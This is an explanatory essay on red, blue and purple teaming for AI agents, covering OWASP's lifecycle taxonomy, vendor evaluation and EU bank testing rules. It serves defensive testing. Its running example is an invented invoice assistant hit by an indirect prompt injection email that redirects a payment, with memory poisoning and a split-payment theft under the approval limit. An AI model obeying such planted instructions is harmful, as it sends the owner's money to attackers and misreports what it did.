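# Red, Blue and Purple Teaming for AI Agents: Roles, Capabilities and Lifecycle Stages

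## Red, blue and purple teams, and what an AI agent is

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. The red team is the people or programs that attack. The blue team builds and runs the defences, detects attacks and responds to them. In purple teaming, the two teams work together and share what they find, so that each attack leads to a tested defence. Governments and companies have tested computer networks with such teams for decades, and AI developers have used the same terms since about 2023. The newest systems they test this way are AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools, data and often memory, and that takes several steps towards a goal on its own.

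### From wargames to unread reports

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to the Prussian army of the early nineteenth century. Its officers trained on Kriegsspiel, a tabletop wargame in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation used the same colours in military simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems.

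In The CyberWire's *First Principles Red Team Blue Team Operations*, a veteran of the US Army's network defence describes a case in which the arrangement worked. The Army's blue team had written a plan to protect its everyday unclassified network against the Titan Rain intrusion campaign. Before using the plan, the team set up the defences on a copy of the network at a test range in San Antonio and told the in-house red team to break through using the intruders' techniques. The red team failed, and the Army's leadership approved the plan for the real network.

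Organisations have often failed to act on what red teams found. In 2012 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that military red teams did not report their results effectively to the organisations they had tested, and that those organisations did not effectively fix the problems. Its *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) found that the fixes were still inconsistent. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a weapon system in which one assessment had found 20 vulnerabilities. The program had corrected only one of them by the next test, and the new test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system.

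Security staff in private companies had the same complaint, which led to purple teaming. In CircleID's *The Purple Team Pentest* (2016), Gunter Ollmann, a security executive, asked why consultants were not surprised when the same attacks worked on the same client a year later. He argued that the defenders received a list of their failures without learning how the attackers had worked. He proposed daily meetings at which the red team explains what it tried and the blue team explains what it saw, followed by a final workshop, in place of a findings report, where each fix is assigned to a named owner.

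By then, Chris Gates, who had recently left Facebook, had published an account of eighteen months of "going purple" in Carnal0wnage's *Purple Teaming Lessons Learned Ruxcon* (2016). He argued that red and blue teams in separate departments get absorbed in beating each other. Facebook put its red team inside the incident response team, under the same management, and had both sides write the report.

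Some people in the field object to the idea of a purple team. *Purple Team Pentests Mean You're Failing at Red and Blue* argues that a red team that keeps its knowledge from the blue team isn't a red team, and that a company with this problem should fix the teams it has. In *Purple Team*, Miessler instead recommends treating purple as a function that links red and blue, and being suspicious of any permanent third team. He seems right about the purpose, which is why "purple teaming" here means an activity and never a department. But the military teams also existed to improve the defences, and the holes stayed open, so somebody has to arrange the sharing.

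The inspector general attributed the unfixed vulnerabilities partly to poor circulation of the reports, which joint work addresses, and partly to organisations not setting aside resources for repairs. Sharing the reports would therefore not have fixed all the vulnerabilities. Officials had already identified a solution for the weapon system with 20 vulnerabilities, and they blamed a contractor's error for the failure to put it in place.

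### The roles

The US standards institute NIST publishes official definitions. In NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* a red team is a group with authority to imitate a potential adversary, and its objective includes demonstrating what works for the defenders. The blue team defends the organisation's systems over a significant period and under realistic conditions. (The same entry has a second meaning of "blue team", a group that reviews a customer's network and recommends improvements. Here the term always means the defenders.)

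Defending a system includes noticing attacks on it. GAO describes tests in which the system logs recorded the testers' activity but no operator looked at them, and one system whose intrusion alarm was red so constantly that its operators stopped paying attention. A red team can expose such failures quickly, but only the blue team can fix them, by changing what triggers the alarm and who reads the logs.

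A small control team, also called the white team, stands between the red and blue teams. It sets the scope and rules of an exercise and can stop it. According to NIST's *White Team*, this group acts as referee in an open exercise. When the red team attacks unannounced, the group consists of the few people who know about the test and make sure that it stays within its limits. Those limits, called the rules of engagement, specify the permitted targets, methods and times, and who must be told of what. They matter because tests can do damage. In some of the weapon tests, a simple scan shut down parts of the system, and one test had to stop for safety reasons.

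How strictly an organisation separates these groups varies, and for some European banks it is set by law. In purple teaming, the groups talk to each other instead of staying separate. *Red, Blue and Purple Teams* (Dale, 2019) describes an engagement in which the blue team shared its screen with the testers, who then needed ten minutes rather than hours to establish that a suspected vulnerability was a false alarm. In the same engagement, the defenders saw crashes in the company's payment platform and could not tell whether the red team had caused them. The two teams went through the logs together and found a real flaw. This is one success story in a vendor-sponsored paper, so it shows how joint work can help but is little evidence of how often it does.

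### What an agent consists of

When AI developers adopted red teaming, they mostly attacked models. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes how the term increasingly came to mean provoking a model into wrong or undesired answers. Majumdar and colleagues object that this leaves out the system around the model. Traditional security teams have the opposite gap. A literature review discussed in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contained no paper in which a cyber red team had exploited an AI component. Agents need testers with both kinds of skill, since much of an agent is ordinary software.

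The model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a mailbox or move money by itself. The harness is the software around the model. It passes the model its context (standing instructions, the user's request and any results returned so far), reads the model's output and carries out any tool calls in it. A tool call is a request for the harness to do something, such as send an email or query a database. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

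Memory is whatever the harness stores and later puts back into the context, sometimes after weeks. Permissions are the limits on what the tools will do for a particular agent, and developers enforce them with standard security controls such as access rights, spending limits and approval steps. A trace is the sequence of inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results recorded in a well-kept log of a run.

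*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop of eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple agents skip some stages and repeat others many times. The survey also grades autonomy from level 0, where a system only makes recommendations, to level 3, where it carries out a task from start to finish with hardly any human involvement. The level describes how much authority people have given the system, so two agents running on the same model can be at different levels if only one has to wait for a person's approval.

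In an invented example, a medium-sized company uses an invoice assistant. Its tools let it read the mailbox that suppliers write to, look up invoices and orders in the accounts database, keep notes, and request payments. The payment system automatically executes requests of up to 1,000 euros, and a clerk approves anything larger. The assistant is therefore at level 2 for large invoices and, in effect, at level 3 for small ones.

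An employee asks the assistant to pay the paper supplier's latest invoice if it matches the order. The harness puts this request into the model's context along with the company's standing instructions and a stored note that the supplier bills monthly. The model outputs a short plan and a tool call for the mailbox. The harness runs the call and adds the supplier's email to the context. The model then outputs a call to the accounts database, which returns the order, the amount of 740 euros and the supplier's bank account. The figures agree, so the model outputs a payment request. The payment system executes it because the amount is under the limit, and the harness adds the confirmation to the context. The assistant then saves a note with the date and tells the employee that the invoice is paid.

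### The same request with a planted instruction

Prompt injection means giving a model manipulative instructions that lead it to act against the wishes of the system's owner. In the direct form the attacker types them in. In indirect prompt injection the attacker plants them in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the attacker is typically not the person using the agent, as OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* points out. (OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security.)

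Suppose the supplier's email contains an extra paragraph, addressed to any automated system that handles the invoice, which claims that the supplier has changed banks and the money should go to a new account. The employee makes the same request as before, and every step is the same until the harness adds the email to the context. The context now contains the company's instructions, the employee's request and a stranger's paragraph, all as text, and the model has no reliable way to tell which of them has authority. On some runs the paragraph has no effect, but on others the model outputs a payment request with the new account number. The request is for 740 euros, is in the correct format and comes from an agent with permission to make it, so the payment system executes it.

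If the employee had pasted that email into a chatbot, the worst result would have been a wrong account number on the screen, where a person could still notice it. The agent's harness turns that output into a transfer.

A line in the standing instructions that forbids new bank accounts is not a sufficient remedy, because it is only more text in the same context. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a control which exists only there is not enforced against injection. It advises testing the tools without the model, by sending crafted requests straight to the software that checks permissions. For the invoice assistant, this means checking whether the payment system accepts an account that is missing from the company's register of suppliers. If it does, the company has a flaw to fix, however well the model resists planted instructions.

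The damage can also carry over into later sessions through memory poisoning, which means planting false or hostile content in an agent's stored memory. If the extra paragraph leads the assistant to save the new account number in its notes, next month's payment may also go to the attacker, even if next month's email is honest and the first email has been deleted.

### How this differs from testing a chatbot

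An agent acts as well as replies, so testers cannot judge an attack by the model's reply alone. The assistant might tell the employee that all is well after paying the wrong account, or write something alarming without paying anyone. Testers can find out what happened from the payment records and the trace. The test can also move real money unless the team sets up dummy accounts first.

An agent's state can also persist between sessions, so a test of the invoice assistant has to include a second session, after the hostile email is gone, to check whether anything from it remains in the notes. Testers have to clear the notes between trials, or one attack will influence the result of the next. Even within a single session, an agent's resistance to one message is weak evidence that it will resist later ones. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a constraint that holds on the first turn may fail by the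 tenth.

Several components can fail together. In the invoice case, the mail filter let through a genuine-looking email, the model followed instructions in text it had been given to read, and the payment system trusted an authorised agent. Each component might pass a test on its own. The server behind an MCP connection can also have the same weaknesses as any other web server. Shahriar and colleagues classify about half of the attacks in the literature as native to agents, which suggests how much a test of the model alone would miss. However, they counted research papers, and the attacks researchers publish may differ from those criminals use.

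Finally, results vary from run to run. Chatbot results do too, but an agent's run has many steps, and a small difference early on can change the later ones. One failed attack therefore proves very little, so testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their stated goal. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a summary of guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes this rate among its measures.

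A low success rate can mislead. Suppose the planted paragraph works on 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A team that tries it 20 times has about a 67% chance of seeing no successes (0.98^20), while an attacker who sends 50 such emails has about a 64% chance of getting at least one payment (1 − 0.98^50). The rate also depends on what the testers count as success. It will be higher if they count payment requests to the wrong account than if they count only money that has left the company, because the clerk will catch some of the requests on larger invoices.

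## OWASP's taxonomy: three roles from planning to operation

OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which works on generative AI and agents, published the *Solutions Landscape – Red Teaming Taxonomy* to help companies decide who does what, and when, in testing a system such as an invoice assistant. The taxonomy classifies what red teams, blue teams and purple teaming must be able to do at each stage of an agent's lifecycle, such as planning, testing or operation.

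The taxonomy covers capabilities and leaves products to companion documents. One capability might be planting an instruction in an email and recording which tool calls follow. A company could get this capability from a commercial platform, from free software, or from two employees with a test mailbox. OWASP separates capabilities from products so that buyers can compare products on the same terms, find gaps, and repeat the evaluation when threats and products change. A buyer who starts from a list of capabilities, rather than from the features vendors chose to advertise, can notice that nothing on the shortlist tests the agent's memory.

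OWASP published its *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026* (2026) in April, alongside two other maps of the market, one for agents and one for language-model applications. Modalavalasa (2026), in *Three Landscapes, One Security Shift*, calls it OWASP's first landscape for red teaming. He contributes to the project and writes for Straiker, which sells agent security. All three landscapes come from one group within the project. That group also runs an online directory of products, according to OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Initiative*. OWASP's *AI Security Solution Landscape* lists the intended readers of an earlier edition, from developers and data scientists to heads of security.

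### The nine stages

OWASP's directory, the *AI Security Landscape*, uses nine stages: scope and plan, augment and fine-tune data, develop and experiment, test and evaluate, release, deploy, operate, monitor, and govern. Dror (2026), in *The OWASP AI Red Teaming Landscape*, describes what the teams do during these stages. He writes for Lasso, which sells a product for several of them, so his account is a vendor's interpretation of OWASP's scheme.

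The red and blue teams start together at the planning stage. They list what the agent can reach, map how an attacker could reach the agent, and write attack scenarios to run later. Dror emphasizes linking each risk to a control most of all. For the invoice assistant, the scenario "a supplier's email changes the bank account" would be linked to the control "the payment system refuses accounts that are missing from the supplier register". Without that link, the red team may later prove that the attack works while nobody knows who is responsible for stopping it.

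The data stage also applies to companies that don't train models, because Dror includes the documents an agent retrieves while working and tool descriptions, the short texts that describe each tool to the model. The red team plants bad data and watches what happens, while the blue team tracks where data came from and who may change it. Poisoned data is hard to find because it may have no effect until a particular condition arises. For example, a false note about one supplier does nothing until that supplier sends an invoice.

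During development, the red team attacks the agent under controlled conditions, using planted instructions and unusual sequences of tool calls. Where several agents work together, it also checks whether a weak agent can get a more powerful one to act for it. Code scanning and plug-in checks continue as for any other software. According to Dror, OWASP also introduces shared environments at this stage, in which the red and blue teams work at the same time and the defence changes during the attack.

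At the testing stage, the teams measure how well the defences work. The attacks run over many turns, and the teams set thresholds for success in advance. Dror notes that they evaluate the defences under both normal and hostile conditions. Testing under normal conditions can show whether a defence also blocks legitimate work. For example, a filter that blocks every email mentioning a bank account would stop the attack on the invoice assistant, but it would also block most legitimate invoices.

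Release is the decision that a version may go live, and deployment connects that version to real systems with real permissions. Dror treats the two together and says that the blue team now switches on filters that inspect the model's inputs and outputs, software that enforces policy, and live monitoring. The red team still has work to do, because the live system can differ from the one it tested. For example, the invoice assistant's test login may have been able to pay at most 1,000 euros, while the live login has no limit.

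The attacks continue once the agent is in use. Dror describes automated attackers and fuzzing (sending large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs) during operation, while the monitoring systems collect records and look for anomalies. Modalavalasa gives the best reason for continuing, which is that the system can change without any change to the company's own code. A tool may behave differently, someone may add an MCP server, or another team may modify an agent further along the chain. After sixty days, the company may therefore be running a different system from the one it approved.

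He concludes that testing has to be continuous, which is also what Straiker sells. The conclusion seems right for an agent with dozens of outside tools. The invoice assistant has a handful of internal tools that change a few times a year, so the company could instead rerun its tests after every change. It would also have to rerun them when the model changes, and an outside supplier may replace the model on its own schedule.

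Governance covers audit trails, reports to management and proof of compliance. Modalavalasa describes both monitoring and governance as spanning the other stages. This fits their content better than treating them as the final stages. For example, an audit trail that starts after deployment cannot show who approved the agent's permissions.

The table gives each role one invented example task for the invoice assistant at each of OWASP's stages.

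| Stage | Red team | Blue team | Purple teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and plan | List the ways an outsider could get money sent to the wrong account | Name the control that should stop each one, and its owner | Agree which attacks to run and what counts as success |
| Augment and fine-tune data | Plant a false bank account in the stored supplier notes | Record where each note came from, and when | Check whether the record leads back to the planted note |
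| Develop and experiment | Send crafted payment requests straight to a test copy of the payment system | Make the system reject accounts missing from the supplier register | Rerun the requests together as each fix goes in |
| Test and evaluate | Send 200 invoices with planted instructions, across several sessions | Count how many the controls stop, and how many honest invoices they delay | Compare both counts with the agreed thresholds |
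| Release | Try to reopen every hole that earlier fixes closed | Confirm that the testers had the same model, instructions and tool settings | Take the open findings to the person who approves the release |
| Deploy | Check whether the live login allows more than the test login did | Set the 1,000-euro limit and a way to cut off access | Rehearse stopping the assistant during a payment run |
| Operate | Try a new disguised invoice each month, within agreed limits | Hold suspect payments and correct poisoned notes | Turn each successful attack into a permanent test |
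| Monitor | Split one large theft into many payments below the limit | Raise an alert for payments to new accounts and for unusual monthly totals | Compare the times of the attacks with the alerts to find what nobody saw |
| Govern | Report which attacks nobody has tried yet | Keep traces long enough to investigate a fraud found late | Review overdue fixes with whoever controls the budget |

Most of these tasks take a few hours and require no special product. In a small company, one person may do both the red and blue tasks, and even large organisations often blur the roles. The grid is still useful in these cases because an empty cell shows a task that nobody has been assigned.

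The split theft in the monitoring row shows why one good test before release is not enough. The clerk must approve payments above 1,000 euros, so an attacker can avoid this review by requesting 900 euros at a time. Each payment looks normal by itself. If the payment system has no check on the account, the company will notice the theft only by looking at totals over time, which a test of single payments does not provide.

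### Red teaming before a read-only trial

The grid does not specify how much freedom the agent should have at each step. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent safety and security, recommends raising the stakes gradually. Developers first replay known failures, then run the agent in simulated worlds with mock emails and documents. Next, they let it use tools in a sandbox, where its actions have no outside effect, and red teams attack it. The agent receives real inputs only after this testing, in what the survey calls shadow mode, where the system blocks every action that would change anything outside. Developers then begin a canary release, in which the agent does a small share of the real work and they can quickly go back to the previous version. Monitoring continues from then on.

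In shadow mode, the invoice assistant would read the real supplier mailbox for a month and write its payment requests to a file. The clerk would pay the invoices as before, and the company would compare the assistant's requests with the clerk's payments. This would show how the assistant handles scanned invoices, reminders and emails that contain two orders, which a red team is unlikely to invent. But the month might not include any attacks, so a month without problems would be very little evidence that the assistant resists planted instructions. The red team has to test that separately. If it does so first, the assistant will also have been tested on hostile text in a sealed environment before it reads the company's real mail.

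Blocking payments does not prevent memory poisoning, so a false account number saved during the trial would still be in the notes when the assistant went live. The company should clear the notes or check each one before it allows real payments.

Qi and colleagues recommend using one sandbox to test whether the agent attempts unsafe actions and another to test whether an attacker can get it past the software that enforces the rules. An agent can do badly on the first test and well on the second. For example, the invoice assistant might often try to pay a stranger while the payment system always blocks the payment. The company would lose no money, but it would depend entirely on that one control.

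The survey also proposes gates, or conditions that an agent must meet before it moves on. At the first gate, the agent must not repeat any serious failure that the developers had already fixed. At the second, the rate of catastrophic events in simulation and red teaming must stay under a cap, such as 0.1%. The third gate applies during shadow mode and the canary release, and a violation automatically restores the previous version.

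To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below a cap of 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 independent runs with no catastrophic events (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). That is feasible for the invoice assistant, whose runs are short, but may not be for an agent that works for hours on one task. The result also holds only for the mix of scenarios in the test, and a real attacker will look for a scenario that the testers left out.

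For hard rules, Qi and colleagues prefer fixed checks to a judge model (a language model that decides whether an attack succeeded), because a fluent justification can mislead the judge. For example, a database query can check whether 740 euros went to a registered account. They also want developers to replay past incidents and red-team attacks whenever the model, the memory policy or the tool software changes. This amounts to purple teaming at set points, and it lets developers keep using the red team's findings after the report is finished.

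### How to recognise a real test of an agent

Many companies will buy their red teaming from outside vendors. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026), many buyers can't tell whether a vendor can test a system's behaviour or only runs a list of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Such lists are easy to collect. In February, OWASP's GenAI Security Project published a guide to the problem, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026). It separates simple systems, such as chatbots, from advanced ones, such as agents that call tools.

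The main difference is whether the testers look for harmful text or, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for agents, for harmful actions. Suppose one vendor types 5,000 stock jailbreaks into the invoice assistant's chat window and reports that it refused nearly all of them. Another sends emails to a test mailbox, reads the dummy payment records, and opens a second session to see what the notes now contain. Because the first vendor checks only the chat replies, it could give a high score to an assistant that pays every forged invoice it receives.

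According to Help Net Security's summary of the guide, warning signs include vendors passing off stock jailbreaks as their own work, promising one-click testing or complete coverage, and judging only what the model writes. Good vendors produce findings specific to the customer's system, have people verify the serious ones, and can test systems that store information between sessions. They also check whether an ordinary user's agent can reach tools meant for administrators.

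The guide calls for different measurements for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot vendor might report how often jailbreaks succeed. For agents, the guide's examples include the rate of unsafe tool calls and how often one agent contaminates another. Help Net Security reports that the guide also warns against scores whose calculation the vendor does not explain. A buyer can ask for the raw counts of attempts, wrong payment requests, and payments that went through.

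Reproducibility is also a criterion, though it is hard to apply to systems whose results vary from run to run. The guide calls for logs detailed enough for a vendor to replay a multi-step attack exactly. A team can do this by feeding the recorded model outputs and tool results back in, which shows how the attack worked. To test a repair, the team instead has to run the attack again many times and compare success rates, because the repaired agent will produce new outputs.

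*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that the red team report a second finding when an attack succeeds and the system's logs don't show how. This gives the blue team something to fix even if the attack was unlikely. The paper also suggests starting by comparing what an agent can do with what its owner has declared. For example, an assistant may still have access to a tool that a developer connected for an experiment and forgot.

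The buyer should also ask how the vendor handles data, since a test of the invoice assistant may expose real supplier records. According to the guide, the vendor should specify how long it keeps prompts and outputs, who can access them, and whether it passes them to another company's model.

The German security firm usd, which sells penetration tests, reviewed the guide soon after it appeared. Its review, *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), calls the guide solid guidance but objects to dividing systems into simple and advanced, because a "simple" chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions through an internal interface. The objection is a good one, because a buyer who classes such a chatbot as simple will order the weaker test. It is safer to ask what the system can read and change, whatever its category.

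usd also finds that the guide gives automated tools too much prominence, which is what one would expect from a firm that sells the time of human experts, though the guide itself requires people to verify serious findings. The firm's third complaint is that the guide neglects the websites, apps and servers around an AI system. On Dror's account, OWASP's lifecycle scheme does include code scanning and infrastructure security. A company that uses the vendor criteria alone could miss them.

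### Vendors on their own map

Straiker contributes to the GenAI Security Project, and Modalavalasa advertises that the company appears in all three of the April landscapes. Other companies also have an interest in the results. In September, OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors, including the security vendors F5 and WitnessAI. Companies that sell testing therefore help fund, and in some cases write, the documents that customers use to choose a test.

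OWASP states that its directory is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement. An entry shows that a product exists and what its maker claims for it. The directory lists 238 commercial and 40 open source entries, and some descriptions read like advertisements, such as one that includes the phrase "the industry's fastest guardrails". One entry under red teaming is a console for small businesses, whose users choose an attack and paste it into their own chatbot. That may suit a small business, but testing an agent's payments and memory requires much more.

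Separating capabilities from products gives some protection against this bias, because buyers can check a product against a list of required capabilities instead of relying on the vendor's description. But vendors can also influence the list. Contributors know best the problems their own products address, and they may sincerely think those problems are the important ones. Dror and Modalavalasa both read the landscape as a case for continuous testing and live protection, and both work for companies that offer the two together.

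The advice does not depend on them. Qi and colleagues, who are mostly university researchers, also recommend monitoring and repeated tests after release. The objection therefore applies more to the choice of products and the emphasis within the documents than to the stages. A company can protect itself by filling in its own grid first and consulting the directory only for the cells its staff cannot cover.

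The number of products at each stage is a poor guide to that work. The directory, which covers AI security in general, lists 110 products under test and evaluate, 45 under scope and plan, and 23 under release. The stage counts add up to 568 for fewer than 300 products, so each product appears under about two stages on average. These counts reflect where companies have found something to sell. Deciding whether an agent is fit for release depends mostly on judgement and authority, so the low count for that stage is a poor measure of its importance.

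### Has red teaming become too narrow?

Majumdar and colleagues published their objection to testing models alone in July 2025, before the red-teaming landscape existed. They also object that AI companies mostly test what they have already built, whereas red teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone carried it out.

They propose seven stages for testing the whole system: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Separate tests of the model run alongside. The organisation should use what it knows about where the system will work to choose which model flaws to look for, and should reassess the whole system when it finds a new flaw in the model. They also want a dedicated blue team to work with the red team until the system is retired.

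OWASP's lifecycle view addresses the objection to testing models alone fairly well. Its stages cover data, tools, permissions and monitoring, and its vendor criteria treat testing only model output as a warning sign. It only partly addresses the objection about timing. The planning stage involves both teams before anyone builds the agent, but the company has already decided to have one by then, and Dror says the teams use this stage to list assets and attack scenarios.

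Majumdar and colleagues would have the red team ask at inception whether the problem needs AI at all, and what the system must never be able to do. For the invoice assistant, these questions could matter more than any later test. The company needs a language model to read invoices in many formats, but not to choose which bank account to pay. If ordinary software always took the account from the supplier register, a planted account number would have no effect, and the red team could spend its time on forged amounts and duplicate invoices.

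OWASP's nine stages don't include retirement. When the company replaces the invoice assistant, its notes still contain supplier details, its login may still work, and the monthly accounts may depend on records that only it produced. A company using the OWASP stages could cover retirement under governance, but it would have to add it itself.

The broader proposal offers arguments and recommendations, but Majumdar and colleagues report no trial in which a seven-stage programme found more problems than ordinary testing. They concede that methods from traditional security may not transfer to AI systems, and that the work is hard to coordinate. The work could also become very expensive if every stage of every small project needed a panel of lawyers, ethicists and engineers.

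Still, Majumdar and colleagues are right that the choice of people limits what a test can find, and they want managers, legal staff and specialists in the system's field to take part. In the invoice company, the most useful person may be the clerk, who knows that suppliers rarely change banks and phones them when they do. OWASP did not list her among the readers of its earlier landscape, and a security team working through a map of products has little reason to invite her.

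## How far to separate the roles: EU rules for banks and what generative AI teams do

The grid of roles and stages doesn't specify how much the red and blue teams should know about each other's work. EU law requires that, at large banks and some other financial firms, the defenders learn of a red team's attack only after it has ended. An interview study of people who test generative AI describes something close to the opposite extreme, in which one employee attacks a system and repairs it the same day.

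### Twelve weeks without telling the defenders

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), governs how financial firms cope with computer failures and attacks. Its Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires selected firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) at least every three years, though an authority can ask for a longer or shorter interval. In such a test, the red team imitates the attackers most likely to target that firm.

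The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure and has been in force since July 2025. It covers systemically important banks, payment institutions that handled more than 150 billion euros in each of the previous two years, and other firms. An authority can exempt a firm whose impact and risks do not justify a test. The Commission modelled the procedure on the European Central Bank's (ECB) TIBER-EU framework for such tests. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) adds practical advice, but the ECB (2025) points out in its guide for the largest banks that only the law is binding.

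Five parties take part, and they learn of the test at different times.

| Party | Who they are | What they do | When they learn of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A public body, represented by at least two test managers | Orders the test, approves the plans and follows every phase | At the start |
| Control team | A few senior employees of the firm | Sets the scope, manages the risks and can suspend the test | During preparation |
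| Threat-intelligence provider | An outside company | Researches who might attack the firm and proposes scenarios | When the control team hires it |
| Testers (the red team) | Usually an outside company | Attack the firm's live systems | Before the testing phase begins |
| Blue team | The employees and contractors who defend the firm | Defend it as on any other day | After the active attack phase ends |

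The firm's top management also knows about the test, because it has to approve the scope. Everybody involved uses a code name for the test where possible. According to the Commission, the test is kept secret because security staff who expect an attack are more alert than usual, so their performance would not show how the firm copes on a normal day.

The threat-intelligence provider typically works for about four weeks. The head of the control team then chooses at least three scenarios, at most one of which may be speculative. The testers attack for at least twelve weeks and report weekly to the control team and the test managers. They try to capture "flags", which are agreed objectives inside the systems that support the firm's most important functions, such as access to a particular payment database.

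When the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to the internal network. One reason is that real attackers may have months to prepare and no legal limits. Another is that a single strong outer defence could otherwise leave everything behind it untested. The testers must list each leg-up in their report, so that readers know which access they were given.

The control team also needs to hear quickly when a defender notices the attack. An employee who discovers it may reasonably start shutting down systems or call the police. The control team has to contain that reaction without revealing the test, for example by saying the activity is a routine local test.

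Neither the Delegated Regulation nor the ECB's guidance on purple teaming mentions AI. The scope of a test depends on the firm's critical functions and the systems that support them, so it could include an agent that handled payments at a large bank. But the rules contain no special method for attacking an agent, and a bank could comply with them without testing one.

### Purple teaming as a last resort, and then as a duty

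Purple teaming appears at two points in the procedure. The first is the attack phase, where the rules allow it only in exceptional circumstances. If continuing in secret would endanger data or important services, the control team's lead can suspend the test. As a last resort, and with the authority's prior approval, the lead can instead continue it as a limited joint exercise. Time spent on the joint exercise counts towards the twelve weeks.

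The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes how this can work. In "catch-and-release", the blue team reports each suspicious sign to the testers over a special channel. If the sign came from the test, the blue team takes whatever step the teams have agreed, such as unlocking an account it had blocked, and the testers carry on. The blue team still practises detection, but a single detection no longer ends the exercise. In a "war game", the blue team also knows the testers' goals. This makes the test less realistic, but it can save a test that the blue team discovered in the first week.

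The second place for purple teaming is after the attack phase, when it is compulsory. The control team's lead tells the blue team what has happened. Within four weeks, the testers deliver a report on what they tried, including the attacks that failed. The blue team then writes its own report, matching each attack step with whatever the defenders detected and the log entries that show it. Within ten weeks of the attacks ending, the two teams replay the whole sequence together. The control team must also hold a purple teaming exercise on topics that the testers and the blue team choose, which may include attacks the testers had no chance to try. The ECB made this exercise mandatory in TIBER-EU as well, to match the law.

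Once the authority confirms that both reports are complete, the firm has eight weeks to submit a repair plan. For every finding, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix, the people responsible and the risk of not fixing it. This requirement addresses the old complaint that nobody acts on red-team reports, although the firm still has to carry out the plan.

### Red and blue work by the same people

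Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. They included employees of technology companies, contractors, university researchers and a product manager. The team recruited them through social and professional networks and referrals. It used the first two interviews to refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers coded the transcripts, and the team grouped the codes into themes.

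In several of the organisations, the same people did red and blue work. One interviewee described researching new threats, simulating attacks, analysing the results and recommending improvements as part of his normal job. Another worked in a team that monitored an app, divided up its parts for simulated attacks and worked out where and how to fix the problems. Ren and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of resources and partly to the need to keep adapting to generative AI.

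Testing usually came late. Eleven interviewees said it happened after developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before public release. By that stage, a flaw in the basic design is expensive to fix. In one project, the red team broke into the back end of a weather prediction system and paused its sensors. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks, although the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

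Few red teams drew on research about users. When asked whom the testing was supposed to protect, interviewees gave answers ranging from teenagers to online shoppers to people who believe things easily. One company recruited particularly aggressive users to join its red team, which may help find malicious uses but is a poor way to learn what confuses an ordinary customer.

Of the 15 red teamers interviewed, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their work. One exception was a tester who had too little convincing misinformation to feed into a system and used ChatGPT to rewrite each item in many versions. The interviews predate the current generation of tools, so the complaint about accuracy may be out of date.

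The sample is small, and more than half of the interviewees had been red teaming for less than a year. Ren and colleagues focused mainly on harmful content and excluded people whose testing did not concern harm to users, so the study provides little evidence about agents that call tools. They also did not compare how many flaws mixed and separate teams found, but their interviews do provide testimony about how the arrangement can go wrong.

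One interviewee said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines, and so try attacks that those colleagues have already prepared for. The ECB has a related worry that bank employees who test their own bank know what it can detect, an advantage that an outside attacker lacks. Familiarity can therefore make a test too hard or too easy for the attackers, and it's difficult to tell afterwards which happened.

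### Who can tell the red team to lose

Separating the teams doesn't solve every problem described in the interviews. One contractor worked on a project with a red team of six junior testers and a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. He also recalled that, on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Separation would not have helped, because the pressure came from above both teams.

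The EU procedure deals with this by bringing in test managers whom the firm does not employ. The firm still hires the testers, and its management knows about the test, so the same temptation exists. But the test managers receive weekly reports, changes to the plan need their approval, and under TIBER-EU they can refuse to recognise a test that the firm has not conducted in the right spirit. A TIBER-EU test also has no pass mark, which gives the firm's management less reason to want a particular winner.

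An outside authority has much less effect if it only punishes the worst offenders. An engineer at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that her company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry because it expected regulators to go after the least compliant. The EU's test managers make that strategy harder because they follow each test from the inside.

A company with an invoice assistant has no such authority overseeing it, but it can copy part of the idea. The person who decides when the red team stops should not be the person whose project will be late if the red team succeeds. In a small company, the finance director could make that decision, since they would have to explain any lost money.

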